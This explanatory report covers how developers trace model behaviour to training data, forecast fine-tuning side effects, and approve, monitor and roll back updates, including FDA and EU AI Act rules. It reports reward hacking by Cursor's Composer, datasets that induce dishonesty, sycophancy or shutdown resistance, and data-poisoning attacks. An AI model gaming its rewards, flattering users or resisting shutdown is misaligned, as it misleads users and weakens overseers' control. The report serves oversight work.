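The developer needs to average results over several runs because two runs on the same data can produce different models. As a control, she should also train a model with an equal number of examples removed at random, since training on less data changes a model too. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted a random half of a fine-tuning dataset, and three of four models gave more misaligned answers than after training on all of it.

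This test can confirm a suspicion about a particular pair, but it's impractical for finding which pairs to suspect. Measuring the effect of every pair in the OLMo data would require retraining the model 378,341 times, which would take one machine 43 years even at an hour per run. The developer might also learn little, because if ten pairs train the same behavior, removing any one of them changes almost nothing.

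### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate what would happen if the developer removed one example *z*, without retraining the model:

score(*z*) = ∇*Q*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

predicted change in *Q* ≈ score(*z*) / *n*

- *Q* is a number that measures the behaviour under investigation, usually the model's loss on the changed answer. ∇*Q* is its gradient.
- ∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on the training example, which gives the direction in which that example was pushing the weights.
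- *H*, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the average training loss. For every pair of weights, it records how the slope for one changes as the other changes.
- *n* is the number of training examples.

Multiplying the example's gradient by *H*⁻¹ gives an estimate of how far the weights would move without that example. Removing the example hardly moves the weights in directions where the loss on the rest of the data curves sharply, but can move them far where that loss is nearly flat. When *Q* is the loss on an answer, a positive score means the example made the answer more likely. Without *H*, the score is the product of two gradients, as in the rule for a single training step.

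The curvature term, *H*, makes the formula hard to apply to large models. For a model with a billion weights, *H* has 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store or invert. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers rarely train neural networks that far.

Researchers therefore use approximations. The crudest, GradSim, ignores curvature. TrackStar estimates curvature from how compressed gradients vary together across the data. K-FAC treats each layer separately and replaces that layer's part of *H* with two smaller tables, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this reduces that part of *H* from 256 trillion numbers to 32 million.

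*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) was the first to apply a refined version of the method, EK-FAC, to language models with at least 810 million weights. The team checked the scores against a mathematical stand-in for retraining, not actual retraining. They studied models before fine-tuning, so their results concern where the range of responses a model can give comes from, not why a finished assistant gives a particular one.

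### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a model with a single weight, *w*, predicts how many days a patient will stay in hospital after an operation. It is trained on three records, with stays of 2, 3 and 7 days. The loss on each record is ½(*w* − stay)², so training sets *w* to the average, 4 days.

An analyst wants to know which records produced that prediction, so *Q* is *w* and ∇*Q* is 1. The curvature is also 1, and each record's gradient is 4 minus its stay.

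| Record | Score | Predicted change if she removes it | Measured change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 2 | +0.67 | +1.0 |
| 3 days | 1 | +0.33 | +0.5 |
| 7 days | −3 | −1.0 | −1.5 |

She removes the 7-day record. The score predicts that the model's answer will fall from 4 days to 3, but after retraining it falls to 2.5, the average of the two remaining stays. The predicted direction and the ranking of the three records are correct, but each predicted change is a third too small. This is because the formula describes the effect of slightly reducing an example's weight in training, and here each record is a third of the data. With 3,000 records, each predicted change would be too small by only one part in 3,000.

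The predictions are less accurate for groups of examples. Adding the first two predictions gives a rise of 1 day if both records are removed, but the answer would rise by 3 days, because only the 7-day record would remain.

### Checking the scores

Researchers check influence scores on real models in much the same way. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes the usual measure, the linear datamodeling score. To calculate it, researchers train many copies of a model on random subsets of the data, add up the scores of the examples in each subset to predict each copy's output, and compute the rank correlation between predicted and measured outputs. For GPT-2, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 subsets, each with half the training data. It also includes a more direct test, in which researchers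 remove the highest-scoring examples, retrain the model, and compare the result with that of removing random examples.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data.

Sindlinger's team asked whether high-scoring examples have anything to do with the behaviour. They trained two small GPT-2-type models, one on all the training data and one after removing every sentence they could find with a particular grammatical pattern. They did something similar for facts, such as which city is a country's capital. For test questions that only the first model got right, they looked at the ten training sentences that most favoured the right answer over a wrong one.

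The share of these sentences that came from the removed group reached 86% for phrases such as "there are few cars", but only 30% for the use of words such as "himself" and 35% for facts. K-FAC was the most consistent of the three approximations and GradSim the weakest. A keyword search scored 100% on "himself", higher than all three.

Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", because both require a word that matches "boy". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences named only one of the two things the fact connected, such as Paris without France. So an investigator who reads the top of the list will often find clues to the cause rather than the cause itself. The experiment used only one training run for each amount of data, so it doesn't show how stable the rankings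 are across runs.

### Tracing a behaviour instead of one answer

A score for one answer can also reflect its incidental details. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) asked a fine-tuned model how to take revenge on someone, and it recommended a weapon in a reply that also mentioned identity checks and free speech law. Ordinary influence functions traced this reply to training material about legal terms and tax relief. When the researchers replaced *Q* with the strength of an "evil" direction in the model's activations, the top-ranked material was about criminality and conspiracy theories. Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining reduced the trait more with this version than with ordinary influence functions on all four datasets they tried.

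Xiao and Aranguri dispensed with gradients. They ran the older OLMo version on pairs of responses and averaged its activations, *ā*, over each response:

change in behaviour = *ā*(new version's response) − *ā*(old version's response)

direction of a training pair = *ā*(preferred response) − *ā*(rejected response)

A training pair scores highly if these two directions are closely aligned. The researchers averaged the first direction over 150 prompts that brought out the fault, ranked all 378,341 training pairs by how closely they aligned with it, altered the top 30,000 and retrained the model. Deleting those pairs cut harmful responses to 2.9%, a fall of 62%. Swapping their preferred and rejected labels instead cut harmful responses to 1.7%, a fall of 78%. Ranking by gradients or by a language-model judge gave worse results. By the researchers' estimate, ranking the whole dataset cost $30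 with their method, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge.

The ranked pairs also revealed a fault in the data, which AllenAI had built by having GPT-4o grade responses from 20 language models. In some pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Changing the suspected data changed the behaviour, which is stronger evidence than a plausible list of examples. But more than a third of the behaviour remained after 8% of the data was deleted, so the ranking must have missed some of the causes.

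### Screening data with persona vectors

Catching such data before training on it would be better. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy. An analyst can use one to screen a dataset as follows.

1. She writes pairs of opposing instructions, such as to flatter the user and to give an honest opinion.
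2. She has the model answer the same questions under both instructions, and a judge model discards answers that don't follow them.
3. As when building a probe, she subtracts the average activations for honest answers from the average for flattering ones. The result is the persona vector, *v*.
4. For each training example, with question *x* and answer *y*, she also has the untrained model write its own answer, *y*′, and calculates

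   projection difference = *v* · [*a*(*x*, *y*) − *a*(*x*, *y*′)]

5. She averages this over the dataset. A large positive value predicts that training will make the model more sycophantic, and the examples with the highest values are the first to inspect.

Step 4 subtracts the projection of the model's own answer because an example can teach a model little if the model already answers that way. If a training answer projects to 3.5 and the model's own answer projects to 1, the difference is 2.5. If both project to 3.5, the difference is zero, even though the training answer is flattering.

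Runjin Chen's team found that these projections correlate with later changes in behaviour, and Xiao and Aranguri describe the correlations as strong. Kowal and colleagues scored 1,000 examples with this method in 142 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions. Leaving out the model's own answers cut the time to 57 seconds. On a dataset of real conversations, training on the 5% that this faster version ranked safest gave the same score for following instructions as training on everything, and a lower score for "evil" (0.8 out of 100, compared with about 2.3).

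*DataShield* (2026) ranks training examples by risk, using a related projection onto a direction for compliance. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 riskiest examples made two models much easier to attack, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 least risky preserved their safety.

Projections work less well when the data doesn't resemble the trait. Training on one of Kowal and colleagues' datasets, which contained mistaken solutions to school mathematics problems, made models score higher for "evil". The faster version sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples in this dataset, and influence functions were more reliable than projection differences. The analyst also needs a model that will display the trait on request. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), models refused in 6 of 106 combinations of trait and model, several of which involved ways clinicians fail.

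An alternative is to use a language model as a judge that reads the data and flags bad examples. In the OLMo experiment, using activations gave better results than a judge and cost less. But Xiao and Aranguri built their direction from examples of a fault they had already found, which somebody screening new data wouldn't have. A judge can also flag a problem that nobody named in advance, which a persona vector can't do because it measures only the trait the analyst chose.

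### Predicting side effects

Some training data changes a model's behaviour even though a reader would find nothing in it to flag. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a dataset of business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, and that Anthropic discovered this only after deployment. The team built an automated search for more such cases and found 6,575 small datasets that each made one of eight behaviours more common. A model trained on one of them, which consisted of everyday questions and answers, apologised repeatedly when criticised.

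In a study of 64 of these datasets, 21 machine-learning researchers tried to pick a behaviour that the dataset induced. They were right in 63% of trials, where guessing would have given 50%. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86%, but that figure overstates how well it read the data. When it missed the behaviour the dataset was designed to induce, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets also induced. It still read the datasets clearly better than the researchers did, naming the intended behaviour in 57% of trials compared with their 21%. Guessing would have given 12.5%. Ye's team chose datasets partly for being hard to read, so the model and the researchers would probably both do better on ordinary data.

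Chen and Lee's team tested forecasting with more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase one of 16 failures, such as deception. Leading models did little better than chance when prompted directly, with areas under the curve between 0.48 and 0.65. Models asked to forecast the effects of their own training scored only 0.448.

The researchers did better by dividing the task. An agent searched each dataset and reported any corrupting patterns, and a language model scored how consistently the data pushed towards each failure. A simple statistical model combined those scores with the failure's usual frequency and the target model's existing tendency towards it. The statistical model reached 0.801 on models and datasets not used to fit it. It relied almost entirely on the strongest push towards any failure, so it is probably better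 at warning that some failure will occur than at predicting which one.

They also used these forecasts to filter a real set of conversations. The filtered data led to the least misalignment, or tied for the least, on multiple-choice tests of four models. In longer conversations with an auditing model, the advantage was within the margin of error.

Forecasts can also come from the untrained model's activations. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, averaged the activations that a dataset produced, *h*, and added them to the model's activations, *a*, while it answered test questions:

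*a*(edited) = *a* + α*h*

α sets the strength. They tried this on data designed, as in subliminal learning, to pass on a preference without mentioning it. Keyword searches and GPT-4o found nothing suspicious in the data. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-14B's answers that named the target.

| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
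| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The first two predictions are good. The third is right about the direction but far too small, and the fourth has the direction wrong. Wang and colleagues also reported the best result over a range of strengths, and a developer who had not yet trained the model might not know which strength to choose. But the forecast for pandas took 449 seconds of computing time, compared with 2,519 for training, so it could be worth running as a quick first check.

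In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder on preference data to find features that significantly distinguished preferred responses from rejected ones. With this method, they found that training on Dolci, a widely used open dataset, made a model easier to talk out of its safeguards. Developers can filter out data that teaches an unwanted trait, or they can add an instruction during training that asks for the trait and remove it afterwards, so that the model associates the trait with the instruction instead of learning it as a general habit.

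### Small pilot runs

A developer can also train a smaller model on the new data, or train the full model briefly, and run the usual before-and-after comparisons. Ye and colleagues' work provides some support for using a small model. They found all of their datasets' side effects using a model with 1.7 billion weights. Of these datasets, 72% had the same effect on all five other models they tried, and 82% had the same effect on a model eight times as large.

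A developer needs to know how often a small model would reveal an effect that occurs in a large one, but these results only show how often an effect found in a small model also appears in others. Transfer was also least common for the datasets where a pilot would be most useful, those that every auditing model had misjudged. Only 53% of these affected all five other models, compared with 84% of the datasets the auditors had judged correctly. Some side effects disappeared when the researchers trained the same model on the same data again, so a single pilot that shows no side effects doesn't rule them out.

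Size may matter more for emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and its severity rose with model size (a correlation of 0.67). Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation with size, but until the question is settled, a developer can't assume that a small model will show the problem.

Running the pilot on the full model avoids that difficulty, but a short run might end before any misbehaviour appears. The same paper found that models mastered their task before they became misaligned, and it recommends testing saved checkpoints throughout training. In most cases, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of the task performance.

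*TuneAhead* (2026) uses short training runs and dataset statistics to predict how well a fine-tuned model will perform. The paper warns that this method does not assess safety and shouldn't be used as a safety filter.

### When the cause is hard to isolate

Often no small set of examples is responsible for a behaviour. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that named both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with many that named only one. A model trained on the full Wikipedia text had learned roughly 660 facts, and a model trained without those sentences failed on only 261 of them. It must have learned the rest from indirect evidence. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) likewise reports that attribution methods perform worse when the training data is redundant. In such cases the developer may have to remove a whole source or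 add examples that counteract the behaviour.

Tracing a change to its data is harder still in reinforcement learning, because there is no fixed list of examples to remove. The model trains on its own responses, so the data depends on what it has already learned. If a developer removed one early prompt, every later response might differ. She can instead search the logs for responses that earned high scores, and retrain without a suspected part of the scoring. For GPT-4o's sycophancy, that would mean retraining without the new signal from users' ratings. Before training, she can inspect only the prompts and the scoring rules, since the responses don't exist yet. Chen and Lee's forecasts covered only supervised fine-tuning, in which developers supply the answers.

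An attacker can tamper with a model by planting poisoned documents in its training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that nearly the same small number of these documents affected models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the largest trained on 20 times as much clean data. Adding clean data therefore doesn't reliably dilute the effect, and it makes a random sample less likely to contain a poisoned document. To keep such documents out, a developer has to check where her data comes from as well as read samples of it.

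### Records that make tracing possible

None of the retraining tests can be run later unless the developer keeps the right records during training.

| Record | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
| A copy of every example, with an identifier | Remove the suspected examples and retrain |
| Where each example came from, and which model wrote it, if one did | Check other data from the same source, and look for traits passed on by that model |
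| The versions of filters and graders, and the scores they gave | Find out how a bad example got in |
| Starting weights, settings, order of examples and saved checkpoints | Repeat the training, and see when the behaviour first appeared |
| For reinforcement learning, the prompts, responses, scores and scoring rules | Find out which responses the training rewarded |

Few outsiders have access to such records. Xiao and Aranguri chose OLMo because it was the only recent, competitive family of open models they knew of whose developer releases the data, training software and checkpoints their test required. A hospital that uses a closed model can report the changed behaviour but must rely on the developer to trace the cause.

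## Approving, monitoring and reversing updates

A hospital has to decide what to do with a new version of a model even if nobody has traced a regression to its cause. It can accept the new version, refuse it, accept it for some patients only, or try it and go back to the old one. It has these choices only if it has prepared for them. It can't go back to a version that nobody kept, and staff can easily bend a limit they set after seeing the results.

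### Limits set in advance, and a person who can refuse

In the earlier test on 1,000 past cases, the new diagnostic model was more accurate overall but much worse for patients over 80. Suppose the hospital had written down three limits before the test:

- overall accuracy must not fall;
- after allowing for chance, no more than 3% of the old version's right answers may turn wrong;
- no group of 100 or more patients may lose more than five points of accuracy.

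The new version meets only the limit on overall accuracy. Of the 800 answers the old version got right, the new one got 60 wrong. Chance could explain about 20 of those, which leaves about 40 regressions, or 5%. Accuracy for patients over 80 fell by 45 points. The hospital refuses the update, and the developer knows what to repair. Without written limits, the hospital would have been tempted to excuse the losses because overall accuracy rose. OpenAI faced a similar choice over its sycophantic GPT-4o update, and gave good test results more weight than its testers' unease.

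Limits offer less protection if a developer can keep trying until a version passes. Suppose a version that ought to fail has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the developer tests ten such versions on separate samples of cases, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. She should therefore record every attempt and confirm any pass on cases she has not used before.

No set of limits covers every fault, so a named person needs the power to refuse an update even when it meets every limit. That person should be able to delay a release because of a tester's vague worry, and should not report to the team whose deadline depends on it. Updates should also require explicit approval, because if silence counts as approval, a reviewer who is too busy to look at an update will approve it by default.

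### Releasing in stages

A staged release limits how many people a bad update can reach before somebody notices. The developer can start in shadow mode, where the new version processes real cases but nobody acts on its answers. The London mammography study kept the model's results out of patients' care in this way, so its badly set threshold sent no women for needless tests. The developer can then give the new version to a small share of users, and increase the share if nothing goes wrong.

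The size of a stage determines which faults it can reveal. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day and sends 1% of them to the new version. A fault that affects one answer in 100 would occur about ten times on the first day. A fault that affects one in 10,000 would occur about once every ten days, and the developer would have to wait 30 days for a 95% chance that it occurs even once. A stage lasting a few days therefore protects most users from common faults but not from rare ones.

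When hospitals roll out an update in stages, they should assign the new version by clinic or ward rather than by request. A doctor who received answers from both versions on the same morning would find it hard to learn when to trust either.

### Why restoring the old weights may not be enough

A developer who has kept the old weights can restore them, but the rest of the deployed system may have changed to suit the new version. Suppose a hospital recalled patients whose scans the old version scored above 0.60, which was 4% of patients. The new version gives lower scores, so the hospital lowers the threshold to 0.40. If the old version scores 9% of scans above 0.40, restoring its weights but not its threshold more than doubles the recall rate. Similar problems can arise if staff have rewritten instructions for the new version, or if other software now depends on the new version's output format.

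The patients or their records may also have changed since the update. If the hospital has replaced its record-keeping software, the old version of the model may never have processed records in the new format. If the developer updated the model because of dataset shift, a rollback restores a version that was already performing poorly on current patients.

A less visible problem is that memories saved by a faulty version can still affect answers after a rollback. Suppose a faulty version of a medical assistant misreads a remark and saves a note that a patient doesn't want to hear about side effects. After the rollback, the old version reads the note and leaves side effects out of its answers, even though its weights are exactly what they were before the update. The developer could restore the memory from before the update, but that would also delete a note about an allergy the patient mentioned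 last week. If she had labelled each note with the version that wrote it, she could review only the notes from the faulty version.

Rolling back a faulty update doesn't undo its effects outside the system. Another model may have trained on the faulty version's outputs and picked up its traits. In a hospital, doctors who have adjusted to the faulty version have to readjust. The rollback also doesn't correct wrong diagnoses that patients have already received. To find those patients, the hospital needs a record of which version produced each answer.

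The developer can prepare for these problems by storing the whole system and keeping the old version running in shadow mode for a while after the update. If the old version starts to fail on current cases, she will know before she needs to restore it.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including software. A manufacturer usually needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let manufacturers instead ask the FDA to authorise a set of future changes along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the plan they submit, which has three parts.

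1. The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The description also covers how often updates will happen, whether software will install them automatically, and whether every copy of the device will get the same change.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes the criteria for accepting a change, and measures to keep the test data away from the people developing the model.
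3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes together.

The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three parts. The FDA issued it on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review.

These documents are recommendations, but the FDA expects a manufacturer to follow a plan once it is authorised. Departing from the plan would generally make the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seek to seize it or obtain an injunction. If a change fails its tests, the manufacturer should record the failure and not make the change. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Retesting is reasonable if, for example, a file was corrupt, but this exception also gives manufacturers some room to keep retesting a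 change. The FDA therefore asks how developers who reuse test data will avoid learning too much about it.

The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the previous version and the original. Suppose the limit is a loss of two percentage points in sensitivity, the share of true cases that a device detects. If five updates each lose one point, all five pass a comparison with the previous version, but the third fails a comparison with the original because the total loss has reached three points.

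One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original sensitivity is 90%, the margin is three points and the retrained version detects 89% of true cases. If the test contains 500 true cases, the 95% confidence interval extends down to 86.3%, so the manufacturer can't rule out a loss of more than three points. With 1,000 true cases, it extends down to 87.1%, which is within the margin, so the change passes.

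A plan limits improvements as well as losses in performance. In another version of the example, the retrained software turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer would need a new submission to advertise this ability, because the plan did not cover it or include a way to test it.

Manufacturers already use these plans. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised them through all three of its main routes to market, including premarket approval, the strictest.

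The plans are weaker on reversal. In a list of example questions, the FDA asks whether the manufacturer will have criteria or a plan for returning devices to a previous version "if applicable", and whether users can opt out of an update, but it makes neither a general condition of authorisation. It also asks whether the manufacturer will run earlier patients' data through the updated model, and whether it plans to communicate differences that matter clinically. These steps would help the first patient in Hatherley's example, whose doctor acted on the old version's diagnosis.

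### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

Before a high-risk AI system goes on the EU market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which establishes whether the system meets the AI Act's requirements. As Ferrario and Hatherley explain, Articles 3(23) and 43(4) require a new assessment after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if it changes the system's intended purpose, or if the provider did not plan it in the initial assessment and it affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems.

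Switching a system from supporting a doctor's decision to making the decision automatically would change its intended purpose. Upgrading a software library would leave the purpose the same, but it could still be a substantial modification if it was unplanned and affected compliance, for instance by making the system less accurate.

The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them in the initial conformity assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. A provider could use this exception for periodic retraining within stated limits.

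| | FDA plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems it covers | Medical devices that use AI | High-risk AI systems in many fields |
| What can avoid a new review | A change that the plan describes, if the manufacturer follows the protocol | A planned and assessed change to a system that continues to learn, or an unplanned change that affects neither compliance nor purpose |
| What leads to a new review | A significant change outside the plan, or usually a change to the plan itself | A change of intended purpose, or an unplanned change that affects compliance |
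| When it applies | Now | From 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws cover |

The EU dates come from the 2026 Omnibus, a law that postponed the high-risk requirements. A provider that wants to use the exception for learning systems will need to plan its updates before the initial assessment.

A manufacturer regulated by the FDA first checks whether a change is in the authorised plan, while an EU provider with an unplanned change must decide whether it affects compliance. The provider's answer may depend on how thoroughly it has tested. A provider that measured only overall accuracy would miss the fall among patients over 80 and might wrongly conclude that compliance was unaffected. The FDA's approach makes this error less likely because reviewers see the test methods in advance, though they can still approve a protocol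 that leaves out an important group.

Under either design, an update can comply with the rules and still change the answers a doctor receives. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that the AI Act is too coarse to deal with such updates because it identifies legally significant changes, while users also need to know about permitted changes that affect how much they should rely on a system.

### Monitoring for changed inputs

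A version that passed every test can still deteriorate through dataset shift. Ferrario and Hatherley describe the usual way to monitor for this. Software compares recent inputs with reference data, often the data that trained the current version, and raises an alarm when the difference crosses a threshold. The response can be to run an extra check, or to retrain, roll back or withdraw the model.

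One common measure of the difference is the population stability index. The analyst divides patients into bands and calculates

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose the share of a hospital's patients in each age band changes as follows.

| Age | Old share | New share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.40/0.50) = 0.022 |
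| 50 to 70 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Over 70 | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.041 |

The index is about 0.06, below the usual alarm level of 0.1. But suppose the model is right for 95% of patients under 50, 90% of those between 50 and 70, and 70% of those over 70. Its overall accuracy would have fallen from 88.5% to 86%, because a larger share of its patients are now over 70.

The index can also trigger a false alarm, because it measures how much the mix of patients has changed and not whether the change is harmful. If the shares had moved to 70%, 20% and 10%, the index would be about 0.18, even though overall accuracy would have risen to 91.5%. An overseer who also knows the model's accuracy in each band can estimate how the new mix affects overall accuracy.

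Small samples can also cause false alarms. With ten bands and 100 patients in each sample, chance alone produces an average index of roughly 0.18, so an alarm set at 0.1 would go off most of the time. Ferrario and Hatherley note that fixed thresholds are often inadequate when conditions keep changing, and that some researchers use adaptive thresholds. But an adaptive threshold may adjust to slow deterioration and fail to flag it, so the overseer should also keep a fixed reference period for comparison.

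### Changed right answers and late outcomes

The relation between the inputs and the right answer can change too, even when the inputs look the same. Suppose a new strain of an infection causes milder fevers, and the model's accuracy for patients under 50 falls from 95% to 80%. With the new mix of ages, overall accuracy drops to 80%, but the index stays at 0.06 because its formula uses only the share of patients in each age band.

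An overseer can detect this kind of change only by comparing the model's answers with what turns out to be true. The truth can take months or years to emerge, as when a screening programme misses a cancer. Until then she has to rely on earlier signs, such as how often the model recommends recalling a patient or how often doctors overrule it. These signs are ambiguous, because doctors may overrule a model less often when it has improved or when they have stopped checking it.

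The model's own answers can also distort the record of outcomes. If a sepsis alert leads a nurse to treat a patient in time, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the alert will look like a false alarm. In screening, women who aren't recalled usually don't have a biopsy, so the record contains few of the cancers the model missed. A hospital can find more of them by asking experts to examine a small random sample of cases, whatever the model recommended.

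### Memory that changes an agent's behaviour

Saved notes can also change the behaviour of an agent, a system that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, developers freeze a leading model's weights when they deploy it, so a hash of the weights would not reveal such a change.

An analyst can separate the effects of memory and weights if she has kept earlier copies of both. Suppose an agent that schedules operations made errors in 4% of tasks before an update and makes them in 9% now. She runs the same tasks with each combination of weights and memory and finds these error rates:

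| | Memory from before the update | Current memory |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 4% | 9% |
| New weights | 4% | 9% |

The memory caused the change, so restoring the old weights would not help. If the analyst suspects a single note, she can remove half the notes, run the tasks again, and keep halving the group that contains it. With 1,000 notes she would need about ten rounds. The search is harder if several notes cause the errors together.

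When each user has a separate memory, a note can spoil one person's answers and leave the average almost unchanged. Monitoring therefore has to detect sudden declines in individual users' results. Copies of memories also contain private information, so the hospital has to decide who may see them and how long to keep them.

### Cursor's updates from live use

Many large developers release a named model every few months. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published two accounts of updating models much more often. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains it on whether users accept its suggestions.

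In a simplified version of the scoring, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the expected score for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Training teaches the model to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Jain reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The benefit was that programmers were interrupted less often by suggestions they didn't want.

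To work out how to change the weights θ, Cursor uses the rule

∇*J* = average of [*R* × ∇log π(*a* | *s*)]

where *J* is the average score, *R* is the score for one action, and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model takes action *a* when the user's code is in state *s*. The rule requires actions from the version in training. After each update, Cursor needs fresh data from the new version, and it gets that data by releasing the new version to users. At the time of Jain's account, each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. Waiting a day for human approval would therefore slow the training down, or force it to use data from an older version.

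*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar process for Composer, Cursor's model for programming tasks. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions, turns their reactions into scores, and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new version for significant regressions and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether a person approves each release.

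In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in users' code, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. These figures come from the model's developer and have no margins of error. They also cover only short-term effects, whereas an edit can stay in a program for months before someone discovers that it created a security flaw.

The account describes two cases of reward hacking. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a low score. Cursor fixed this by counting those requests as failures. In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer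 was making fewer edits, and changed the scoring.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training but also harder to get away with, since real users notice when a model fails them. This argument is only partly convincing, and works best for failures that users notice quickly and that the scoring counts against the model. While Cursor was discarding examples with broken requests, users' annoyance at them did not correct the model. Users also sometimes reward the fault itself, as they did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

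### What is confirmed about learning from use

Cursor's accounts show that a company can use users' live reactions to update a language model's weights several times a day. The model still learns in separate steps, from the combined data of many users, and Cursor can test each version before release. By contrast, a model that changes its own weights during a conversation might have no fixed version to test.

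The more ambitious goal is continual learning, in which a model keeps adding to what it knows without losing earlier abilities. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, while other commentators doubted that developers need one. The main obstacle is forgetting. Most of the models that Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned stayed close to their earlier test scores, so Transformer's description of forgetting as sudden and complete is too strong for fine-tuning in general. But each model was fine-tuned only once, and repeated updates could do more damage.

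Mixing in old data reduces forgetting. Researchers are also trying new designs, such as Google's Titans, which adds a small memory module that updates its own weights when it receives surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. If a product used such a module, an overseer would have to save the module's weights at regular intervals, because a record of the main model's weights would not include the changes.

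Developers have an incentive to train models on data from real use. The essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that AI companies waste this data, even though answering users takes 30–50% of a company's computing power. The data could be especially valuable for teaching skills such as running a business, which are hard to practise in a simulation. This incentive is not evidence that the leading companies have started to train in this way.

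Developers who update a model frequently sometimes start a new release from an earlier stored model instead of the latest version. Cursor says it built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the same open model it used for the earlier Composer 2. Returning to a stored model can remove some of the faults introduced during live training, if the new training doesn't reintroduce them.

### Whether human approval can keep pace

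One update every five hours is about 34 a week. A reviewer who spent an hour on each would have little time for anything else, and an hour isn't enough to repeat the detailed comparisons a hospital would want.

Automatic tests can check every version, but they can miss a slow decline. Suppose each update lowers accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, starting from 90%. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a tester would need about 160,000 questions for each version to detect one such fall reliably. After a week, the total loss would be about ten points, and a tester could detect it by asking the current version and last week's version roughly 200 questions each. People can therefore supervise fast updating better by regularly comparing the current version with a fixed reference version than by inspecting every release.

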